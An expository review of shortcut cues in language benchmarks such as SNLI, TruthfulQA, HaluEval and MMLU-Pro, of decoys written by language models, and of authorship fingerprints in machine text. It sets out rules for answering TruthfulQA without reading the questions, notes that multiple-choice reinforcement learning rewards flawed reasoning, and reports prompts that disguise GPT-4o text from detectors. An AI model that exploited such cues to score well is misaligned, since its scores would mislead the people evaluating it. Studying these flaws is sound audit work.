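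Workers may have picked up some of these methods from the instructions, which included a worked example about two dogs running through a field. Its true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and in its possible sentence some puppies were running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to true sentences in SNLI, and purpose clauses are typical of the possible ones. Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers. This fits the evidence, but they could not test it because they had no second group of workers who saw a different example.

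Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten inference data sets. In two of them, SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote the hypotheses. The classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI, about twice the 34.3% from always guessing the most common label, and about 55% on MultiNLI. In the other eight, people only labelled sentence pairs that a program had assembled, or a program converted data from another task. The classifier just predicted the most common label on four of those eight, and beat that baseline by between 4 and 21 points on the other four.

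The largest of those four gains came from an automatically generated data set with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", on which the classifier scored 86.6% against 65.4%. Knowing that judges can be aware of things may be enough to do well on it. Automatically generated data can therefore contain cues too. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend across the ways the data sets were built, although the largest relative gains were on the two that people wrote.

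In one of the failures, the classifier missed a difference that people can use. In a data set about pronouns, a program replaced an ambiguous pronoun with each noun it might stand for, which produced hypotheses such as "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can tell that this is probably the wrong reading without seeing the original sentence, but the classifier scored 49.95%, no better than always giving the same label. The whole data set has about 3,400 examples, too few for a model of that kind to learn about dogs and thieves.

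### Warrants that differ by a "not"

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test built from about 2,000 arguments in the comment sections of news sites. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the decoy is that they all do. If the decoy were true, choosing another search engine would make little difference, and the reason would support the opposite claim.

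Crowd workers wrote the warrants, which had to be worded similarly but lead to contradictory claims. Adding or deleting a "not" is an easy way to meet both requirements, and the word appeared more often in the correct warrant than in the decoy.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, became suspicious when BERT scored 77% on this test in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for people without training. They retrained it on the warrants alone, and the best run still reached 71%, with chance at 50%. They also measured the coverage of individual words, which is the share of items in which a word appears in only one of the two warrants, and their productivity, which is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. For "not", coverage is 64% and productivity is 61%.

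These numbers give the expected score of a solver that uses only the word "not". It picks the warrant with "not" when only one has it and guesses otherwise, so it is right on 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 of the items, or about 57%. In the test portion, on which Niven and Kao scored BERT, coverage is 77% but productivity is only 52%, so the same rule scores just under 52%. "Not" therefore can't account for most of the gap between chance and the 71%. Niven and Kao list other cue words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did. Presumably it combined many weak cues, most of them unidentified.

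They concluded that cues account for all of BERT's performance. They reasoned that warrants alone give 71%, adding the reason adds four points and adding the claim adds two, for a total of 77%. But these are the best scores out of many runs, and the gains don't appear in the median run, so they are a poor basis for a sum. The median run scored 67.5% with warrants alone, 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added, probably because many of the later runs failed to learn anything. Better evidence for the conclusion is that BERT's best score fell to 53% on a version of the test in which every warrant is correct in one item and wrong in another.

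### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA is the best-documented case, because its creators revised it after one audit and other researchers then audited the revision. It originally tested free-form answers. Its creators wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception or superstition, with several true and false answers to each. Many of the false answers were paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognise the same mistake in different words.

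The makers also turned these lists into a multiple-choice test with one true answer and four or five false ones. The paraphrases that had helped the grader now let the solver rule out options, because only one option can be right and any two that mean the same thing must both be wrong.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post prepared with Mark Kurzeja, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) turned this into two rules. The first is to discard any option that implies another. Among the answers to whether water can be turned into wine, "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" implies "Yes, water can be turned into wine". If the first were correct, the second would be too, so the first can't be the only correct answer. The same rule also eliminates an option about miracles, leaving two of the four.

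His second rule is to pick the odd one out. One question asks what happens to people who stare at their own handsome reflection in a lake. In five of the six options they fall into the lake, drown, die or fall in love with themselves, and in the sixth nothing happens. The rule works because the five decoys are all versions of one myth and the true answer is not. A solver can find the answer from the similarity of the decoys alone, without knowing anything about lakes or seeing the question.

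Turner checked 256 questions by hand and found only 37 on which neither rule worked. A decision tree that applies the rules and guesses among the remaining options would score 79.6% with the questions hidden, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The best published result from a model that saw the questions was then 80.8%. Turner calculated the 79.6% from his own judgments of where each rule applies, and he later noted an error that makes it slightly too high. When he had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules instead, also with the questions hidden, the tree scored 66.6%. This is a better measure of how a working detector would perform, and it is still about three times chance. The rules came from a person who noticed the cue in the options, not from training a classifier.

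### The binary revision

TruthfulQA's makers responded in January 2025 with a version that pairs each true answer with a single false one, so there is no odd one out. They chose the false answers by hand to capture the misconception, and kept them similar to the true answers in format and length where they could. This version has 790 questions, because 27 of the original 817 had no suitable false answer.

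The makers also argued that earlier scores were probably sound. If the extra options had been helping, capable models should have done better on the old version than on the new one, but nearly all of them did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing is right half the time with the new version's two options and less than a quarter of the time with the old version's five or six. Suppose a model knows none of the answers. On the old version, it picks the odd one out in half the questions, which by Turner's count works 73% of the time, and guesses in the rest. It would score about 48% on the old version and 50% on the new one, so the comparison would not reveal that it used the shortcut.

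The revision removed one cue, but the true answers could still be told apart from the decoys. Chandak and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B classifier on the answers alone, and it picked the true one in 83% of the held-out pairs, so total variation is at least 0.66. If they held out half of the 790 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, and chance can't plausibly explain the result.

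The 83% is harder to interpret for TruthfulQA. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the true answer is that the seeds pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. Both answers can be checked against ordinary knowledge of the body without seeing the question. Qwen3-4B has a good deal of such knowledge, and training on labelled pairs may have taught it little more than to pick the answer that fits this knowledge. A score of 83% without the passage would discredit a reading test, but TruthfulQA is supposed to measure the ability to tell true statements from false ones, so an unknown part of the 83% reflects the intended skill.

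### An audit with six features

Namjoo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a classifier that cannot know anything about watermelons. It receives six numbers for each answer and no words:

| Feature | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| Opening negation | Whether the answer begins with a negative such as "No", "Nothing" or "There is no" |
| Negation count | How many of the answer's words are on a list of 14, which includes "no", "not", "never" and "can't" |
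| Hedging rate | Hedges such as "may", "often" and "probably", divided by the number of words |
| Word count | The number of words |
| Average word length | The average number of characters per word |
| Vocabulary variety | The number of different words divided by the total number of words |

Unlike the 83%, this classifier's accuracy of 68.9% and AUC of 0.715 cannot be due to knowledge of the facts.

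The makers' efforts to match length mostly succeeded. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6. Hedges are too rare to matter much, at about one in every 20 true answers. The two sides differ mainly in negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negative, compared with 6% of the false ones, and true answers average 0.52 negations, compared with 0.15 for false ones. A solver that labeled an answer true if it opened with a negative and false otherwise would be right 59.5% of the time.

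Most of the signal comes from three words. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and none. Every answer containing "nothing" in this benchmark is therefore true, but the word helps with fewer than one question in twelve. When Namjoo and colleagues took "no" off the list, accuracy fell to 63.4%. Adding 13 other negative words, such as "without" and "hardly", made almost no difference.

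The classifier does no worse without the opening-negation feature, even though that feature shows the most striking gap. This is because the two negation features overlap, since an answer that opens with "No" also has a negation count of at least one. Removing one feature at a time understates the importance of any cue that the classifier can recover from another feature. When Namjoo and colleagues removed both negation features, AUC dropped from 0.715 to 0.592. That is still well above chance, so the remaining four features also carry a cue, though a much weaker one.

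As in the story task, the cue comes from what the writers were asked to do. The questions are about things that many people wrongly believe, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so the true answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues themselves warn that a negative answer to such a question is often semantically appropriate. The makers could match the lengths of the answers without changing what they meant, but removing the denials would have been harder.

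Negation still seems to be a shortcut cue. Denials are common among the true answers because of how the makers selected the questions, not because denials tend to be true in general. A solver that denied everything would score better than its ability warranted, but would do badly on questions whose surprising answer is yes. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new questions and answers with the cues reversed, and the six-feature classifier got every pair wrong.

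They also compare their 68.9% with a public leaderboard, where the best model had 66.9% on TruthfulQA in May 2026. They note that the two figures measure different things, because the leaderboard models are given the question. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the leaderboard as a measure of truthfulness, but it is not evidence of how those models reached their answers.

### The same six features elsewhere

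Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Texts that the classifier judged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Answers, the false ones machine-written | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Medical answers, the false ones machine-written | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 55.8% | 0.591 |
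| MultiRC | Answers to reading questions | 60.5% | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Machine-written sentences | 72.7% | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Factual claims | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| ANLI | Hypotheses | 53.0% | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 58.3% | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | Answers to science questions | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Solutions to everyday physical problems | 50.2% | 0.509 |
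| RTE | Hypotheses | 48.7% | 0.500 |

The accuracies are hard to compare because the labels are not always balanced. On OpenBookQA, rejecting every answer would also score 75%, and the AUC of 0.542 shows that the features add little. Every benchmark except RTE has an AUC significantly different from chance at the 0.05 level. RTE has only 277 items, and its 95% interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so the audit could easily have missed a modest cue. PIQA has 3,676 texts, enough to make an AUC of 0.509 statistically significant, but a solver would gain almost nothing from such a weak cue.

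A low score in this table is weak evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcut cues. Namjoo and colleagues chose the features with TruthfulQA in mind, and they miss cues in SNLI. A classifier using six features scores 55.8% on SNLI, which the audit treats as a two-way choice. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on a three-way choice, where chance is much lower, with a classifier that used the words themselves. Words such as "sleeping" and "outdoors" give away a label in SNLI without changing an answer's length or its number of negations.

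The two highest scores belong to benchmarks with machine-written decoys. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Without the features that depend on length and word form, AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544. Length accounts for only part of the score on MedHallu, where word count alone gives 0.710 and all six features together give 0.821. Such flaws also spread when new benchmarks reuse items from old ones. HaluBench, a later collection, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, and on those items the six features reach an AUC of 0.971.

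HaluEval QA also shows that a solver can fail to use a strong cue, in this case answer length. The classifier's accuracy of 94.4% implies a total variation of at least 0.89. Turner and Kurzeja found that an even simpler rule, which calls an answer invented if it has more than 27 characters, is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, was right 62.6% of the time when given the background text, the question and the candidate answer. It would have scored about 30 points higher if it had applied the length rule.

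## Experiments in which a language model writes the decoys

The two strongest cues in that audit, in HaluEval QA and MedHallu, are hard to interpret because the decoys are both false and machine-written, and a detector could be responding to either difference from the true answers. If one language model writes both the true and the false sentences, authorship can't explain the cue, and whatever the detector still finds must come from the writing task itself.

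### Three models with the crowd workers' instructions

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, ran this experiment on SNLI. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, including the example about two dogs running through a field, and added only a request for a machine-readable format. Each model had to write three sentences for every photo caption: one true, one possibly true and one false.

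For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the true sentence and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the false one. The crowd worker's false sentence said the two women were in the living room. Each model wrote 133,629 sentences for training and 6,525 for scoring, split evenly among three classes, so guessing gives 33% accuracy.

The researchers checked 300 sentences from each source by hand. They agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama-2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of the labels in SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. The models' sentences had few words in common with the SNLI sentences for the same captions, so the models had not simply copied SNLI from memory.

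BERT, trained on the sentences without the captions, chose the right label for 96% of GPT-4's sentences, 91% of Llama-2's, 86% of Mistral's and 72% of the human-written ones in SNLI. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, this is 0.94 for GPT-4's sentences and 0.58 for SNLI's.

GPT-4 therefore left the strongest cues even though its labels were at least as reliable as the crowd workers'. Checking each sentence against its caption would not expose these cues, because they appear only when many sentences are compared. A sentence about two women swimming in a pool correctly contradicts a caption about two women hiking, but GPT-4 also wrote about swimming for many other captions.

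### Swimming in a pool

The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in the training sentences GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions. Sentences with the word make up about a third of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions, and more than 10,000 contradictions contain the exact phrase "swimming in a pool". The crowd workers also favoured one word, "sleeping", but it occurs only 1,747 times in the human training set.

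A solver that labels every sentence containing "swimming" a contradiction and every other sentence "definitely true" would be right about 44% of the time on GPT-4's text. The same rule with "sleeping" would score about 34% on SNLI, only a point above guessing.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from individual words, only the ten most informative words. It scored above 60% on each model's text but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI, where the crowd workers' cues are spread over many more words.

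Some of this repetition may come from the procedure. The crowd workers had an FAQ that told them not to reuse the same sentence. The models could not follow such advice, because they handled each caption in a separate request and had no record of their earlier output. The researchers had also set the models to favour likely words, which tends to reduce variety. SNLI also had many writers with different habits, whereas each new data set had only one. This difference partly explains the gap between 96% and 72%.

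Other give-away words come from the prompt's three example sentences, which were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Outdoors" signals a true sentence in the text of all three models. Mistral used "There" 16,707 times, 99% of them in true sentences. In Mistral's text, "sitting" and "couch" each signal a false sentence. In Llama-2's text, "catch" signals a sentence that might be true.

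This supports Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion that the same example had primed the crowd workers, in whose writing "couch" also signals a false sentence. It doesn't prove it, since people and models might well write "outdoors" without having read the example. A test would be to change the example and see whether the give-away words change too. That would be much cheaper with a model than with a crowd, but Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, which they list as a limitation.

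### Training on one writer and scoring on another

Proebsting and Poliak also scored each classifier on the text of the other writers. The table gives BERT's accuracy, always without the captions:

| Trained on | Scored on SNLI | Scored on Llama-2 | Scored on Mistral | Scored on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
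| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every classifier does best on its own writer's text except the one trained on SNLI. That classifier scores 88% on GPT-4's sentences, 16 points higher than on SNLI's human-written ones. Naive Bayes shows the same pattern, scoring 82% on GPT-4's sentences and 64% on SNLI's. GPT-4 seems to use the crowd workers' tricks, such as making a caption vaguer or picking an incompatible activity, more consistently than the workers did.

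By contrast, a classifier trained on GPT-4's text gets only 65% on SNLI, which people wrote. It may have done well in training by relying on "swimming" and a few other words, without learning the rarer cues needed to classify human text.

Proebsting and Poliak note that classifiers trained on one model's text do better on the other models' text than on SNLI, and suggest that the models may share similar biases. The table supports this only weakly. SNLI is the hardest text for nearly every classifier, so a low score on it may reflect the variety of human writing rather than biases the models share. Much of what carries over between models also carries over from human writing. The classifier trained on human sentences beats those trained on Llama-2 and Mistral when tested on GPT-4's text, and trails them by only three to five points on Mistral's.

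These experiments can't detect cues in the relation between a sentence and its caption. In the longer study, Proebsting and Poliak found some by looking for words that tend to occur together across the two. GPT-4's contradictions were unusually likely to mention women when the caption mentioned men, and to mention men, suits or business when the caption mentioned women. A solver that sees the caption could learn to treat a change of gender as a sign of contradiction.

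### Instructions and authorship

In each of these data sets one model wrote all three classes, so BERT must have reached 96% by recognising which instruction GPT-4 was following, not by distinguishing GPT-4 from another author. The three instructions lead to different distributions of text. For example, GPT-4 can safely write a true sentence by claiming less than the caption does, but this doesn't help it write a false one. The story cloze task had the same weakness, although one worker wrote both endings to each story.

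Mixed authorship can also create a cue. Suppose an engineer writes the genuine footbridge proposals and a language model writes the decoys. The model may have an authorship fingerprint, a regularity of wording or format that reveals who wrote a text, whether or not the text is correct. If the model always writes "ensure" where the engineer writes "make sure", that difference alone gives the decoys away, even if each one would fool an expert.

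The two kinds of cue need different remedies. The tester can remove the fingerprint by having one author reword all the proposals, but the decoys will still recommend pontoons and causeways because the instruction was to propose something that fails in a flood. A more varied instruction would make those recommendations less common, but it wouldn't remove the fingerprint.

If she has decoys from both the engineer and the model, she can also measure the fingerprint separately by training a detector to tell the two sets apart. All the decoys are wrong, so the detector's accuracy can't come from recognising genuine proposals, and it reflects the difference between the two authors.

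### Exam questions with added options

Many multiple-choice benchmarks now mix the two sources. Chandak and colleagues trained their Qwen3-4B classifier on the options alone for several of them. The last column of the table applies the rescaling for the number of options:

| Benchmark | Source of the decoys | Options | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Human examinations | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
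| MMLU-Pro | Partly GPT-4-Turbo | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | Assembled with help from language models | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| YourBench's version of MMLU | A language model | Probably 4 | 61% | 0.48 |

They tentatively conclude that the growing use of machine-written options makes shortcuts worse. All three benchmarks with machine involvement have higher rescaled scores than MMLU. SuperGPQA is informative because it expands GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose makers took explicit steps to prevent shortcuts.

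Some of the cues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. Each of the nine decoys lists three components, and the right answer lists six. Another question asks for a change in entropy. The nine decoys are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the right answer is "0" with no unit.

MMLU-Pro is also the clearest example of mixed authorship. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra options that expanded questions from four choices to ten. In a question that keeps its original four, people wrote the right answer and three decoys, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other six. A detector that could only tell human-written options from GPT-4-Turbo's would narrow the choice to four and be right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If it then did as well on those four as the classifier does on MMLU, it would score 39%, almost exactly what Chandak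 and colleagues observed. Telling the two sources apart perfectly could therefore account for nearly the whole difference in rescaled scores between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, even if each GPT-4-Turbo decoy were excellent on its own.

That arithmetic is not a finding, but there is evidence that models choose different decoys from people. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) gave several language models a question with its correct answer and asked for good decoys. The models' decoys resembled one another but generally did not resemble the human ones, even for SciQ, a public set of science questions that the models could have seen in training. The comparison measures overlap between sets of decoys. It makes it more likely that a detector could identify the author of a single option, but doesn't establish it.

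### Why the benchmarks are hard to compare

Rescaling only roughly corrects for the number of options. Suppose the detector rejects each decoy independently with the same probability, then guesses among the remaining options. To score 39% with four options, it must reject about 37% of decoys. At that rate it would score only 16% with ten options, so to reach 41% on MMLU-Pro it must reject about 78%. Under these assumptions, MMLU-Pro's decoys are far easier to reject than the rescaled scores of 0.19 and 0.34 suggest.

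The questions also differ. MMLU-Pro drops easy questions from MMLU and adds harder questions from other sources, many of them involving calculation. A list of ten numbers offers different cues from a list of ten legal principles, whoever wrote them, so the higher score might come partly from the new subject matter.

The benchmarks also had different amounts of training data. A classifier with more examples can find fainter cues, so some of the differences between benchmarks may come from how well the classifier learned.

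A fairer test would hold all of this constant. The tester could take the MMLU questions that remain in MMLU-Pro and build two sets from them, both with the original right answers, but one with the three human decoys and the other with three of GPT-4-Turbo's. Both sets would have four options per question, the same subjects and the same number of training examples. The set with machine-written decoys would still combine both kinds of cue. Separating them would require a third set in which GPT-4-Turbo had also reworded the right answers.

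### A test written entirely by a model

A language model wrote the questions, right answers and decoys behind the 61% in the last row of the table. *YourBench* (2025) describes a program that turns documents into test questions. To test the program, its makers rebuilt seven MMLU subjects, such as astronomy and nutrition, from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $15 in total. They call the questions "MMLU-style", which suggests four options and a chance level of 25%.

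The makers' main evidence for the quality of the rebuilt test is that it ranked eight language models in the same order as the original. The correlation was much weaker, at 0.38, when they compared the models' scores subject by subject. Agreement on rankings is also weak evidence about cues, because the ranking stays the same if every model ignores a cue or if all of them benefit from it equally.

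Their own results give an idea of how large the cue is. When given the questions, Llama-2 7B scored between 34% and 52% on the seven rebuilt subjects, and the first version of Qwen 7B averaged 60%. Chandak and colleagues' classifier did about as well as Qwen 7B without seeing the questions. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same test, but its result shows that a respectable score on this test does not require knowledge of astronomy or nutrition.

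The 61% may also overstate how well a general writing habit gives the answer away. The standard errors that *YourBench* reports imply about 5,500 questions across the seven subjects, all drawn from a few pages per subject. If Chandak and colleagues split these at random, questions from the same page ended up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier may have memorized which planet or vitamin is often the right answer.

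Even in this test, the model may not be the only author of the right answers. YourBench's standard procedure requires the model to support each answer with exact quotations from the document, so a right answer may borrow its wording from Wikipedia's human editors, while the model has to invent the decoys. Proebsting and Poliak's data is less affected by this problem, because GPT-4 wrote the true and the false sentences from the same caption.

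### Decoys that mislead a solver

Cues in machine-written decoys matter for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the key, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, point out that multiple-choice questions also reward bad reasoning that happens to end at the right option. They write the chance of this, given flawed reasoning and n options, as

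(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where λ is the share of blind guessing and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option to the decoys for some other reason. Adding options reduces only the second term. If the decoys are weak, s stays high however many there are.

Researchers tested how a decoy's strength affects training by cutting MMLU-Pro questions down to the right answer and one decoy. They measured a decoy's strength by its share of a reference model's wrong answers. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% on the ten-option test after training with the weakest decoys and 47.0% after training with the strongest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and 53.2%, respectively. Decoys picked at random did almost as well as the strongest ones, so the main benefit came from avoiding very weak decoys.

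The models could also write decoys for their own training. Guo and colleagues reduced the questions to two options and had the model write eight more. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 52.4% to 56.1%, below the 58.6% from training on the original ten options. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of those original options, though Guo and colleagues describe them as human-written, so machine authorship alone can't explain the shortfall.

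A decoy that is strong by this measure can still contain a shortcut cue. The reference model is given the question and may choose a decoy because it reflects a common misconception. An answer-only classifier, trained on the options without the question, might reject the same decoy because it is half as long as the right answer. Testers who use a model to write or select misleading decoys would therefore still need to check them with an answer-only classifier.

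### Detectors that find nothing

Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model with about 500 million parameters. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU and on the revised TruthfulQA. On the ten-option benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it learned nothing, and even its training error didn't fall. They attribute this to an inability to connect so many options with their labels. A tester with only DeBERTa might have declared both benchmarks free of cues, although Qwen3-4B scores four times the chance level on one of them. Checking the training error helps avoid this mistake, because a detector that can't fit even its training examples provides no evidence about the decoys.

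A score below chance can mislead in a similar way. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a hypothesis-only experiment with two versions of Google's Gemma model. Their F1 scores were between 77 and 88 with both sentences, but between 21 and 29 with the hypothesis alone, which is below the 33.3 expected from random guessing among three labels. The paper concludes that the data is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

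F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's items it finds. If the three classes are equally large and the score is averaged over them, a model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 33% but an F1 of only about 17. Scores of 21 to 29 are therefore to be expected from a model that defaults to one label, such as "neutral", when it has no premise, which it can do whether or not the hypotheses contain cues. Training a classifier on labelled hypotheses, as Proebsting and Poliak did, would be a much stronger test.

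## Authorship studies and the difference between machine-written and wrong

A detector trained on a test with mixed authorship, such as MMLU-Pro, may learn to recognise a model's writing without learning anything about correctness. How serious this problem is depends on how easily a classifier can recognise that writing.

### What a fingerprint consists of

Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They collected 11,000 responses from each chatbot and used 10,000 of each set to train a classifier to identify the source. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% by chance. When the only options were ChatGPT and Claude, it was right 99.3% of the time.

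To find out what the classifier relied on, they removed different parts of the responses and trained a new classifier after each removal. Markdown, which appears in the table, is a plain-text notation for headings, bold type and lists.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole response | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
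| The Markdown, with all other text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice therefore provides most of the evidence for which chatbot wrote a response, and even very common words contribute. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chatbots. Stock phrases also help, since ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of a response (a word or part of one) was enough to identify the chatbot with about 50% accuracy.

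These were full chat responses, and accuracy kept rising until the classifier had about 256 tokens. A decoy of a dozen words contains much less evidence about its author.

Punctuation is a more familiar sign of machine writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays on everyday topics, then asked again with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, bullet points and bold type, but its effect on em dashes varied:

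| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – |

Freeburg proposes that models learn from Markdown-heavy web text to mark boundaries with dashes. On this account, models keep using em dashes despite the instruction because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation, and later training strengthens or suppresses the habit. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The only model that Freeburg examined before its later training produced four em dashes in 8,186 words. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to falsify, since it is consistent with both high and low rates.

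The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so a high rate doesn't prove that a machine wrote a text. If GPT-4.1 wrote 12-word footbridge decoys at its essay rate, roughly one in eight would contain an em dash, compared with one in 26 at the human average. A detector would need other cues for the rest. A detector that learned to look for GPT-4.1's dashes would also find few in GPT-5.4's writing.

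Grammar can also distinguish machine-written text from human text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and compared their continuations with the originals on six scales. The linguist Douglas Biber built these scales from 67 features, grouping those that tend to occur together, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which both signal narrative. Most models' continuations were more informational and more explicit in their references than the originals, but some matched the human style closely.

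Perplexity is another measure of regularity, and it is low when a language model can predict a text well. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that for one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human-written news summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own, although a model might be expected to predict its own writing better than a person's.

### Telling people from machines

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) tested how well countable features distinguish machine text from human text, whereas the chatbot experiment compared models with each other. The features include em dashes, curly quotes, Markdown, connectives such as "Moreover", and polished words such as "utilizing". A logistic regression on these features reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark that includes machine-polished and machine-rewritten text, and 0.88 to 0.91 on another benchmark,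 DetectRL.

The full detector uses the internal activations of a language model as it reads the text. It added 13 to 24 points on MIRAGE and 9 to 12 on DetectRL, so the list leaves out a good deal of the fingerprint. The list also covers more than style, since it includes the length of the text, leftover labels such as "[Assistant]:" and capital letters in the middle of words, which can result from deliberate attempts to confuse detectors.

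The full detector learned some cues that are specific to the people in the data. It associated words such as "analysed", "programme" and "bloke" with human writing and words such as "behaviors", "color" and "favorable" with machine writing, presumably because many of the human writers were British. The detector also did worse when the genre changed. Its AUC was above 0.99 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of text, but 0.83 when it was trained on news and tested on creative writing.

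### Disguised and inherited fingerprints

A prompt can make a model's writing harder to recognise as machine-written. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, collected 846 reflections by engineering students on learning a second programming language and had GPT-4o write 100 for each of three prompts. They asked a language model how likely each text was to be written by a machine. Their effect sizes convert to an AUC of 0.92 for the plain prompt, 0.73 when the prompt asked GPT-4o to sound like a student, and 0.57 when it also asked for typos and informal language.

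The last figure suggests that the disguise nearly worked, but only against an untrained detector. The reflections with typos averaged 1,578 characters (standard deviation 180), and the students' averaged 440 (standard deviation 317). A classifier trained on length alone would separate them almost perfectly.

On short answers, the detector usually ranked the students' work as more machine-like. With the typo prompt, a GPT-4o answer scored higher than a student's in only about 20% of comparisons. A classifier with labelled examples could reverse that ranking. In programming, asking for beginner's mistakes raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.82 on one exercise and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.76 on another.

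Paraphrasing can also hurt a detector much more if it isn't retrained. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the chatbots' responses, then trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. They conclude that the fingerprint is partly in the meaning, though a paraphrase may also keep the original's length and order of points. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey, cites a detector that wasn't retrained, for which paraphrasing cut the share of machine texts caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that language models pull a text towards their own style, so rewriting can also add a fingerprint.

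Models can inherit fingerprints through distillation, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained 19 usable students, each on the output of one of three teachers, and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. They measured how much better the student predicted each candidate's text than an earlier version of the student did, and this identified the right teacher every time. Measuring only overlap in wording, without comparing against the earlier version, worked for one teacher but never for another. They also found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and so do their students.

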